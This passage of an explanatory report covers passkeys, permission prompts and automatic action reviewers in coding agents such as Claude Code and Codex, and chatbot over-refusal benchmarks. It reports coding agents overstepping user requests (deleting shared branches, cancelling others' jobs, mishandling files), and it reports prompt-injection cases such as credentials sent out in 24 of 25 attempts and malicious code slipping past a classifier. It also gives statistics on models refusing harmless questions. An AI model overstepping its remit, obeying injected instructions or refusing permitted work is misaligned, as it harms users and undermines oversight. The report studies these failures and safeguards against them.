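3. The user unlocks the passkey with a fingerprint, a face scan or the device's PIN, none of which goes to the website.
4. The device uses the private key to sign a message that covers the random number and the address.
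5. The website checks the signature with the public key and lets the user in.

Suppose a customer follows a link in a fraudulent email to an almost perfect copy of their bank's site and doesn't notice that one letter in the address is different. Their device has no passkey for that address, so it signs nothing, and the customer has no password to type. A thief who breaks into the bank's login database finds only public keys, which can't be used to log in.

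Each time someone logs in with a passkey, the browser checks that the site's address is an exact match, a task Herley thought was not worth users' time. Users of the email program PGP had to work out which of a pair of keys they needed. Passkeys also use key pairs, but the user never has to choose a key or know that there are two.

### How many people use passkeys

Most of the available figures come from organisations with an interest in passkeys. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes them, estimates that 5 billion are in use. *The State of Passkeys 2026* found that 75% of consumers had enabled a passkey on at least one account, but only 49% of people regularly used passkeys where they were available (FIDO Alliance, 2026).

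Records of actual logins give lower figures than surveys. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Passkey Index October 2025* (2025) uses confidential data from nine member companies. On average, 93% of their accounts could have had a passkey, 36% did, and 26% of logins used one. Dashlane, whose password manager also stores passkeys, analysed its users' logins up to June 2026. Passkeys made up 28% of logins at Google, 18% at PayPal, 17% at Amazon and 8% at eBay, according to *Passkey Authentications Double but Adoption Still Slow* (Muncaster, 2026). People who pay for a password manager probably care more about security than most, so the share among all customers may be lower.

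The same nine companies reported that 93% of passkey logins succeeded, compared with 63% for other methods. A passkey login took 8.5 seconds on average, while methods such as emailed or texted codes took 31.2 seconds. The FIDO Alliance also reported 81% fewer login-related help desk incidents. Some of the difference in success rates may come from the users, since people who set up a passkey may have newer phones and fewer forgotten accounts. The companies were also early adopters who chose to take part. Still, few security measures are both quicker and safer than the alternatives, and even a much smaller advantage would be worth having.

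### Lost phones and leftover passwords

A passkey is easy to use until its owner loses the device that holds it. A synced passkey guards against this because a service such as a password manager copies it to the owner's other devices, but anyone who takes over the account with that service may also get the passkeys. A passkey that cannot leave one piece of hardware avoids this risk, but its owner needs a spare. Biometric Update's *Passkeys now pervasive but passwords persist in enterprise authentication* reports that consumers choose synced passkeys and businesses mostly choose hardware-bound ones. An employee who loses a device can usually ask the IT department to confirm their identity, while a customer of a free email service may have nobody to ask.

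Someone who has lost every copy of a passkey must recover the account another way. Andrew Shikiar, the FIDO Alliance's chief executive, claimed clear success with sign-in but described account recovery as another chapter, according to Biometric Update's *With passkey sign-in secured, FIDO Alliance looks to frontier of digital credentials*. If recovery relies on an emailed link or a texted code, a thief can target the link or code instead of the passkey.

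The old password causes a similar problem. Most sites keep it as an alternative, so a fake site can display a message that passkeys are temporarily unavailable and show a password box. Even a customer who always logs in with a passkey can be caught this way, because the protection again depends on the customer noticing something odd. Adding a passkey makes logging in easier immediately, but it fully protects the account from phishing only when the site stops accepting anything a fake site can collect.

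More education is unlikely to complete the switch to passkeys. *The people who know passkeys best are still typing passwords* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey for Yubico and Okta, which both sell login products. In the survey, 87% of security professionals knew about passkeys, but 43% still used passwords to log in at work. Some of them may have had no choice because their work systems didn't accept passkeys.

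Dashlane wants more companies to make passkeys the default and eventually to require them. Few require them yet, although the owner of Yahoo Japan has set its users a deadline of spring 2027. Chrome could tighten its default once nearly every public site had a certificate, but almost two-thirds of accounts at the nine companies in the FIDO Alliance's index still had no passkey in 2025. A site that dropped passwords then would first have had to move most of its customers to passkeys and find a safe way to restore access for those who lose their phones.

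## Permission prompts in coding agents and automatic approval

A coding agent does software work on the user's computer by reading and editing a project's files and running commands. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used examples. Coding agents at first asked users about almost every step, whereas Google held back Chrome's connection prompt until most people would rarely see it. By 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both had evidence that many users approved prompts without much thought or turned them off, and both built an automatic reviewer to answer the prompts instead.

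### What a coding agent asks and how users stop it asking

When Claude Code launched, it could read files freely but needed approval to write a file, run a command or use the network, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. Someone who asked it to fix a failing test might get separate prompts to run the test, edit a file, download a missing library and run the test again.

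Permission prompts exist because agents sometimes do more than the user intended. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's incident log. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", perhaps meaning the copies on their own machine, and the agent tried to delete the shared ones. Another said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have been a colleague's. An agent may also obey instructions that an attacker has planted in a file or web page, which is known as prompt injection.

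Users can avoid the prompts in several ways. They can add an allow-rule, which is a line in a settings file that approves a type of command in advance, or click "don't ask again" on a prompt, which has a similar effect. They can also switch to a mode that approves all edits within the project folder, or to bypass mode, which turns off nearly all prompts and checks. One way to start bypass mode is with an option named "dangerously-skip-permissions".

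Many people use these shortcuts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had manually created an allow-rule for shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), and that this share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. About 62% had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

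An allow-rule can also cover much more than the user intends. A developer tired of approving Python scripts may allow every command that begins with "python". But a Python script can delete files or send them to a stranger, so the rule approves almost anything. Anthropic found that 5% of users allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules like the Python one. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those who wrote their own rules, but either way, about half or more of those who wrote rules had given the agent nearly unlimited permission.

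OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority allowed every command starting with "python". It also describes a settings file that always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with no checks.

These shortcuts, including "YOLO mode" (running an agent without permission prompts), sometimes cause harm. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that gaps in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the action was approved automatically, and in 31, the prompt showed the command but not its effect on the files. (A few reports must belong to both groups.) Such reports exclude sessions in which the same settings did no harm, so they can't show how risky a shortcut is.

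### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that leads people to approve repeated prompts without reading them. Anthropic noticed it within weeks of Claude Code's launch. In the company's 2026 figures, users approved 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it had published earlier, but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for whole tasks.

The 97% approval rate is weaker evidence of fatigue than it looks. If 99 of every 100 commands are harmless, a perfectly attentive user will approve 99% of them. OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which can't get tired, approved 99.1% of the requests it received. The contrast with plans is stronger evidence, since it shows that the same users do object to some things. But people probably reject plans mostly because they want the work done differently, and few developers have strong views on routine commands such as listing the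 contents of a folder.

Plans are also easier to judge, because a plan comes once per task and describes the task in ordinary language. The survey *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, which gives the user less information than any other common design. A prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but any danger is inside the script, so a user who reads the whole prompt still doesn't know what they are approving.

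Developers' own accounts are consistent with this. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that reviewing defeated the purpose of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". People tend to overstate how careful they are, so the true share of careful readers may well be lower.

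However, about 77% of respondents said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 56% said they would never grant an agent full administrator rights.

Experience changes how people supervise an agent. The Decoder reports Anthropic data in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Over the same range, interruptions rose from about 5% of the agent's work steps to about 9%. Some experienced users seem to have stopped approving each step and instead watch the work and interrupt when it goes wrong. This is a reasonable way to supervise one agent, but it is much harder with four running at once or with one that works overnight.

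Operating systems had similar trouble earlier. Older versions of Android listed an app's permissions when the user installed it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites a 2012 study by Felt and colleagues, which found that few users paid attention to the list or understood it. Windows Vista (2007) interrupted users whenever a program requested administrator rights, and after many complaints Microsoft made Windows 7 ask less often by default. Android users saw the permission list once per app, but a developer using a coding agent may see dozens or hundreds of prompts a day. The information needed to judge an agent's action may also be outside the prompt, in an earlier step or in a file the command refers to.

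### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic ran an experiment to measure how often people catch a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with those of its automatic classifier on the same commands.

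The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the classifier allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
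| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Human review would have added little to the classifier. Testers caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too. Requiring both to approve each command would have stopped 943 of the commands, or 89.6%, which is barely better than the classifier alone, and users would still have had to answer every prompt.

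An 89% catch rate still leaves a good deal of risk in a program that works unattended for hours. Suppose an agent attempts ten dangerous commands and the classifier has an 89% chance of stopping each one, independently of the others. The chance that it stops all ten is

0.89¹⁰ ≈ 0.31,

so there is a 69% chance that at least one gets through. On average 1.1 of the ten would run, compared with 8.6 if the testers were in charge. Real mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because a classifier that misjudges one command will probably misjudge a similar one a minute later. That makes a clean record more likely than 31%, but it also makes it more likely that several commands get through together.

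Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the drop, though testers who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start. Even early in a session, testers approved about five of every six dangerous commands, so fatigue can't have caused most of the failures, and rest breaks wouldn't have prevented them.

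If attention does run down, asking more often can make people less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion by modeling a reviewer who tires, not by testing people. The testers' catch rates can illustrate it. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, five of them dangerous and evenly spread, and the user approves or blocks each one. If the user catches 17% of the dangerous actions in the first 50 prompts and 5% after that, they will stop 2.5 × 0.17 + 2.5 × 0.05 = 0.55 of the five on average. Now suppose a filter shows the user only the 30 most suspicious actions and overlooks one of the dangerous ones. If the user stays attentive throughout, they will stop 4 × 0.17 = 0.68 on average. The filter gives a slightly better result, but most of the dangerous actions get through in both cases.

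### How far to trust the 13.6%

Anthropic sells Claude Code, and the result supported a change it wanted to make, since an agent that interrupts less gets more work done. The testers also had nothing of their own at stake. A person paid to work in somebody else's test environment may reasonably assume that nothing there matters, while a developer with three days of unsaved work might read the prompts more closely. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated and the commands were clearly dangerous, which should have made them more careful than usual. It is hard to say which effect was larger.

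The experiment also compared only one kind of error, failures to block. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%, so the 89% means little without the false positive rate, which Anthropic measured on different data.

In an independent experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading recent bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones, more than four times the rate in Anthropic's study.

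These participants were also role-playing, so a lack of personal stakes can't fully explain the 13.6%. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, there were only 18 of them, and more than a third should have been refused. A Claude Code user may see hundreds of cryptic but harmless commands in a row. The kinds of action also differed, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but Yan's result suggests that people can review an agent's work reasonably well when the prompts are few and readable and some of the actions should be refused.

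Even then, participants approved many overreaching actions. In a second group, a model approved 8 of the 18 actions by itself and referred the other 10 to the participant, including all seven that overreached. Participants blocked only 53.9% of the overreaching actions. A third group wrote their own standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves, and they blocked just under 40% of the overreaching actions. Writing rules in advance seems to have made people more willing to approve actions, but Yan could not tell why from this design.

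### How Claude Code's automatic check works

Claude Code's replacement for the prompts is called auto mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced it in March 2026 as a middle path between constant approval and no checks. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the company's documentation, and its earlier account of the design, an action goes through these steps:

1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules. Rules that forbid a command hold in every mode. Narrow allow-rules still count, but auto mode suspends the broad ones, such as blanket approval of Python.
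2. Reading files and editing ordinary files in the project folder need no further check. Developers can normally review and undo such edits with version control.
3. Most other actions, such as shell commands and network requests, go to the classifier, a separate language model. It receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's actions. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve something dangerous, or the contents of web pages and files, where an attacker may have planted instructions.
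4. A fast first stage gives a yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, a second stage reasons through the same material before deciding.
5. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent learns the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. The user gets a notification and can approve a retry.
6. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Once the user approves an action, auto mode resumes.

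If the classifier gives no answer, Claude Code blocks the action. Step 6 returns the decision to the user, and people showed poor judgement in the 1,053-tester study. But a user who has seen no prompts for an hour may take more notice of one that follows three blocked attempts, although no published experiment has tested this.

By default, the classifier blocks actions such as deleting files in bulk from cloud storage, releasing software to customers, or disabling a security test. The user can lift many of these blocks by naming the exact action. "You can force-push" (overwrite a project's shared history) is too vague because it doesn't name the branch. The user cannot lift hard denials this way. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve sending code or passwords to an outside destination, even if the user asks. Auto mode is meant to remove friction, but here some is kept deliberately,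 and the user must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

Users can also state limits in conversation. If someone writes "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes until a later message lifts the ban. But Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space, which may remove the instruction. A written deny rule isn't lost this way, but a user who has just told the agent not to push may not realize they need one.

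The early error rates show that reducing interruptions meant missing more dangerous actions. On 10,000 actions by Anthropic employees, the first stage alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. The second stage cut that to 0.4%, or about 40 actions instead of 850. But in a set of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, the first stage missed 6.6% and the full check missed 17%, because the second stage's reasoning led it to approve more dangerous actions.

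With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In a separate set of 1,000 artificial attempts to smuggle out data, the full check missed 5.7%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, it might wrongly treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as consent to overwrite the shared history. Anthropic wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action.

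Anthropic later strengthened the classifier against attacks devised by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Its miss rate on Apollo's artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had not seen some of those attacks, so the improvement did not come only from fitting the classifier to known examples.

### Sandboxing and OpenAI's Auto-review

A sandbox limits what an agent can do whether or not anybody approves. The operating system confines the agent to certain folders and, in Claude Code's version, blocks network access unless the user allows it. Because the agent can do little damage outside the sandbox, it needs to ask for permission less often. Anthropic's sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. Most users of the company's Cowork product can't read shell commands, so they can't judge whether to approve them. For Cowork, Anthropic therefore went further and ran the agent's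 code in a separate virtual machine.

A boundary can stop an attack that review misses. In an internal exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into pasting ordinary-looking instructions into Claude Code. Hidden among them was a request to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instructions came from the user, they didn't conflict with what the user seemed to want. Blocking the network connection would still have stopped the transfer.

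Sandboxes have usability problems too. Each new tool may need configuring, and work that depends on the network or on other parts of the computer won't run until somebody allows access. That access can permit more than it seems to. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions could make Cowork upload a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account, because the sandbox had to let the agent reach Anthropic's servers. Anthropic then changed the connection to accept only the user's own credentials.

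OpenAI's Auto-review combines a sandbox with a reviewing agent. Codex works inside the sandbox, and only its requests to leave go to the reviewer. According to Trębacz and colleagues, of a typical 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. Codex found a safer alternative for 4 of the denied actions and stopped to ask the user about the other 3. Without the reviewer, Codex would have asked the user about all 720.

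OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation sets out the details, and the main differences from Claude Code are these:

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | Most shell commands, network requests and edits outside the project | Requests to go beyond the sandbox or its policy |
| What the reviewer receives | User's messages, project instructions, agent's actions | User's messages, agent's visible messages and actions, relevant tool outputs |
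| After repeated blocks | Asks the user after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Stops work after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 |
| Published miss rate for overeager actions | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of artificial cases |

The two miss rates come from different tests, so we can't use them to judge which reviewer is better. OpenAI's reviewer can use a tool's output to check whether a job belongs to the user, which Anthropic's classifier often can't do. But that output may also contain an attacker's text.

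Claude Code can run auto mode and a sandbox together. If too many harmless actions need review, OpenAI advises adjusting the sandbox because that is safer than relying on the reviewer to approve them. Anthropic and OpenAI both warn that automatic review does not guarantee security.

### Evidence from real use and outside tests

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real work. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. In 6.3% of the manually approved sessions, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions, the agent took a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database.

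Users chose their mode rather than being assigned one at random, and they may well choose manual approval because the work is dangerous. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), published on Anthropic's own site, describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who uses auto mode for most things but checks each command by hand when a session touches live infrastructure. If others do the same, manual sessions will include more of the work in which serious harm is possible, and they would look worse even if manual review were just as good as auto mode.

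The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. Suppose the safety systems flag 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 in auto mode. Serious harm would then occur in about 6 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 7 of every 10,000 in auto mode, which reverses the comparison. These flagging rates are invented, but Anthropic published no rates that rule them out. The field data is consistent with auto mode being safer but doesn't establish it. The experiment is better evidence because both reviewers were given the same commands.

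The classifier does much worse in tests that focus on unclear requests. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that exceeded that scope. This was partly because of step 2, which kept edits to project files from reaching the classifier. These edits made up more than a third of the actions that changed something, and an agent can often get the same result by editing a file as by running a command. Among the actions it did review, the classifier missed 70% of those that exceeded the scope and wrongly blocked 32% of the acceptable ones.

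Ji and colleagues deliberately chose hard cases and don't think their figure contradicts Anthropic's 17%. They ran the test in the spring, before Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Still, people often give vague instructions at work, and a user who says "tidy this up" has probably not decided how far to go. A permission prompt at least makes the user decide, if they read it.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test resistance to prompt injection. None of the 72 attack scenarios, each run ten times, succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% of attacks succeeded against a GPT-5.6 model with Auto-review. (OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly afterwards.) But only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the newest Claude models in bypass mode, which has no classifier. Nearly all of the resistance in this test therefore came from the models themselves,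 so the test provides little evidence about how much the classifier adds.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode was better than asking people to approve every few steps, but pointed out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of the injection results. Since the March launch, he had objected that an AI-based check can give different answers to the same question. He also noted that auto mode lets agents install the outside software a project lists, some of which an attacker may have tampered with.

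Less than three weeks later, Willison (2026) reported that a security researcher had got malicious code past auto mode. In a few runs, the agent noticed the code and tried to shut it down, but the classifier blocked the command. Willison and the researcher both concluded that unattended agents should run in a sandbox.

### Auto mode as the default

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. It also stopped charging those users for the extra computing the classifier needs, which removed a small reason to prefer bypass mode. Users who had chosen another default kept it, though some got a one-time offer to switch. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps on the same plans. By 12 November, auto mode was the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions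 on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Some sessions still start with manual approval, including sessions at organisations that use Anthropic's settings for American health-privacy law. Anyone else can switch back to manual approval with a keyboard shortcut.

The change reached people who had never turned their prompts off, and its effect depends on what they did before. Users who came from bypass mode gain a check they didn't have, and those who clicked "approve" without reading probably gain too, judging by the testers. Users who read and understood every command could be worse off. Nearly half of the practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' survey said they read every command, but probably far fewer understood them all.

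The engineers Vorwerck interviewed mostly combined automatic approval with some manual review. At Gusto, the classifier had blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions since mid-May. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro used auto mode for all his own coding but read the agent's reviews of colleagues' work before they went out. A manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. The vendor selected these satisfied customers, so their accounts can't show how common these habits are. But each of them had kept a few prompts for the actions that mattered most to them, and Anthropic also still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to live systems. People are more likely to read such prompts when they see a few a day rather than hundreds.

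## Chatbots that refuse harmless questions

A developer who disagrees with a coding agent's permission prompt can click "approve", but a chatbot user has no such button to override a refusal. When a model refuses a request it should have answered, which is called over-refusal, the user goes without a harmless answer. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program written in Python. The request is routine, but it happens to contain the phrase "how to kill a python".

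Like the cook who asked about poisonous mushrooms, the programmer can reword the question, using "stop" instead of "kill", but first has to guess which word caused the refusal.

### How training ties harmless words to refusal

Developers teach a model to refuse by training it on harmful requests paired with refusals, but the individual examples don't mark which words made the request harmful. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a request for help making a fake testimonial video, with actors posing as customers. Only the deception is harmful, but the request also contains "Can you help me" and "create a video", and the model can learn to associate those phrases with refusal too.

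To test this, they had a language model rewrite the harmful training requests to be harmless. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening it legally. They then gave refusal training to an altered version of Meta's Llama 3 that rarely refused requests. Before training, it refused 3.6% of the harmless rewrites. After training on harmful requests alone, it refused all of the rewrites. When ordinary requests with helpful answers carried 80% of the weight in training, it still refused 71%. The rate dropped to 45% for loose paraphrases that shared little wording with the originals, which suggests that the model was reacting largely to a request's resemblance to the originals.

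The type of harmless example mattered more than the number. The model refused 96% of a set of school maths problems when its training data included about 22,000 general-purpose examples, but only 1% when it instead included 248 harmless rewrites of the harmful requests. With the rewrites, however, the model complied with 8% of the harmful requests in one test, up from 1.4%. Xue and colleagues used small models and a crude training method, so their figures are a poor guide to how often a commercial chatbot refuses, but they show how the problem can arise.

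### What researchers found inside the models

Each layer of a model turns a request into a long list of numbers, called a representation. In *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers called probes to tell 100 malicious requests from 100 ordinary ones using only these numbers. The probes did this well in three models. But when the researchers gave them 100 harmless requests that only sounded harmful, the probes classified these much like the malicious ones. When the researchers translated the representations of these harmless requests back into words, they got a mixture of "sure" and "unfortunately".

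The probes had learned only from clear cases, where separating alarming topics from dull ones would have been enough. The models might therefore still represent the difference between harmful requests and look-alikes in a way the probes didn't detect. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, plotted the representations in a small Llama 2 model and found that the two kinds of request were visibly separate at layer 13 but overlapped more and more in later layers. The model may therefore work out part of the difference midway and then use it poorly, although a two-dimensional plot leaves out much of the information in these representations.

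Chen and colleagues also asked why look-alikes drift towards refusal even when the training data labels them correctly. For a given look-alike, they defined a margin

m = log(probability of the refusal) − log(probability of the helpful answer).

Every training example pushes the model's parameters in some direction. After one small training step on harmful requests,

change in m ≈ step size × (overlap with refusing − overlap with answering).

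The overlaps measure how closely the push from training on harmful requests matches a push toward refusing the harmless look-alike, and how closely it matches a push toward answering it. Chen and colleagues found a larger overlap with refusing, so each time the model is trained on a harmful request, it also becomes more likely to refuse the look-alike. The pushes from harmful requests are similar to one another and add up, while those from harmless requests vary more.

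*Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) reports that when a model wrongly refuses a question, words that could begin a real answer are still among its candidates for the next word, but the model doesn't select them. A method that adjusts the odds of such words reduced refusals of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones by 10.35% on average, while refusals of malicious requests rose very slightly. At least some over-refusal therefore seems correctable without teaching the model anything new about harm.

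### How XSTest and OR-Bench count refusals

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions written by hand to look like unsafe ones, with 25 for each of ten types. Some use a word with two meanings, such as "coke", while others set violence in a video game or ask for a fictional character's private details. The test also includes 200 unsafe questions, made with small edits to the safe ones, such as changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person". Without these, a model that answered everything would get a perfect score.

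People sorted every response into one of three groups. Full compliance meant any direct attempt to answer, even a wrong one. Full refusal included replies that offered only an alternative, such as decorating a piñata instead of smashing it. Partial refusal mixed the two, such as a reply that objected to "killing time" at an airport and then listed ways to pass the time there.

Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partially refused another 21.6%, so its over-refusal rate is 38%, or nearly 60% if partial refusals count. It fully refused 24 of the 25 questions about violence in a safe setting, such as a game. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% of all the safe questions, mostly ones about the private details of fictional characters.

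Many of Llama 2's refusals came from its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before the user's message. Without it, full refusals fell to 14% and partial ones to 15.6%. Meta stopped recommending the prompt after Röttger and colleagues published early results and others complained.

Newer models soon answered nearly all of XSTest. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built a larger and harder test, *OR-Bench*. They had a lightly restricted model write harmful requests in ten categories, then rewrite each one as five requests that sounded harmful but weren't. Three other models voted on whether each rewrite was safe, and 80,000 passed. From these, Cui and colleagues selected a hard set of about 1,000 that several of the largest or newest models had refused. They counted refusals on the full set by searching for typical refusal phrases, and on the hard set by having GPT-4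 judge the replies.

| Models compared | Earlier model: hard prompts refused | Later model: hard prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, March 2023 and January 2024 | 57.4% | 12.7% |
| Llama 2 70B and Llama 3.1 70B | 96.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude 2.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.8% | 43.8% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.7% | 88.0% |

These rates are high partly because the hard set contains only prompts that models had refused. Claude 2.1 refused 73% of the full set of 80,000 prompts. Cui and colleagues consider the full set a better guide to normal use, although its prompts were also written to provoke refusals.

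Some of the "safe" prompts may also deserve a refusal. When Cui and colleagues checked the three voting models against experts' labels, the models had passed 16% of the harmful prompts as safe. If one rewrite in ten was harmful, about 1.8% of the final set would be, or roughly 1,450 prompts. That is more than the whole hard set, and prompts that models had good reason to refuse would tend to end up there. Other prompts are debatable. Most people would want a chatbot to tell a shopkeeper which shoplifting methods to look out for, but they might disagree about whether it should tell someone legitimate ways to keep assets from being discovered.

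### Why one model can have several refusal rates

Anthropic's recent system cards, the test reports it publishes with new models, show far lower rates. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, refused 0.04% of harmless requests that came with plenty of context, according to the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*. But it refused 0.67% of harmless questions related to child safety, about 17 times that rate, according to *Section 8*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview refused only 0.04% of the child safety questions and 0.01% of those about disordered eating.

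Newer models sometimes refuse more harmless requests than older ones. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of them, up from 0.13% for Opus 4.1, according to *claude opus 4 5 model card alignment and safety*, a post about the Opus 4.5 system card. The refusals were mainly in areas such as chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. Anthropic later described Claude Opus 5's over-refusal rate as among the lowest of any recent model.

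The gap between outside tests and a company's own can be much wider. Anthropic reported very low over-refusal for Claude Fable 5 on topics such as its usage policy and users' wellbeing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes two independent tests of Fable 5. In Artificial Analysis's test, the model handed about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions, to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

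All three results can be true at once. The tests asked about different subjects, and the 8% counts tasks that another model answered, so those users would have received a reply, if perhaps a weaker one. Even with identical counting rules, the mix of questions can decide the result. Imagine a model that refuses 0.1% of ordinary questions and 30% of look-alikes. On a test in which 1% of the questions are look-alikes, its rate is

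0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 30% ≈ 0.4%.

On a test made up entirely of look-alikes, it is 30%, although the model hasn't changed.

*AOR-Bench* (2026) tested models that take spoken requests, using audio that seems harmful but isn't. Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% and MiMo-V2-Omni 45.4%. Adding a written description of the background lowered the average rate for every model, and changing the system prompt could noticeably change a model's rate. Refusal rates are mainly useful for comparing models that took the same test under the same instructions, so Qwen3-Omni's 48.8% and Claude's 0.04% don't show that Qwen3-Omni is a thousand times more cautious.

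### What a stricter threshold costs

A chatbot that refuses nothing has an over-refusal rate of zero, so this rate needs to be reported alongside the share of harmful requests that get through. Many classifiers give each request a score, and the provider chooses the score at which the product blocks a request. The table shows results for an imaginary classifier on 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful.

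| Block requests scoring at least | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests refused | Extra harmless refusals for each extra harmful request stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 40 | 45 | – |
| 70 | 15 | 234 | 7.6 |
| 50 | 5 | 630 | 39.6 |
| 30 | 1 | 1,260 | 157.5 |

Lowering the threshold from 90 to 70 stops 25 more harmful requests and turns away 189 more innocent users. Lowering it from 50 to 30 stops only 4 more harmful requests and turns away another 630 innocent users. As the threshold falls, more innocent users are turned away for each additional harmful request stopped, because the remaining harmful requests look increasingly ordinary.

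Choosing the right row requires a judgement about how bad a miss would be. If the worst outcome is an insulting poem, 90 may be strict enough, but if it is help with a weapon that could kill thousands, wrongly refusing 158 users for each request stopped could be well worth it. A provider therefore has good reason to set different thresholds for different subjects. However, the table makes strict settings look more effective than they are, because it counts a harmful request as stopped even if the person rewords it and succeeds a minute later.

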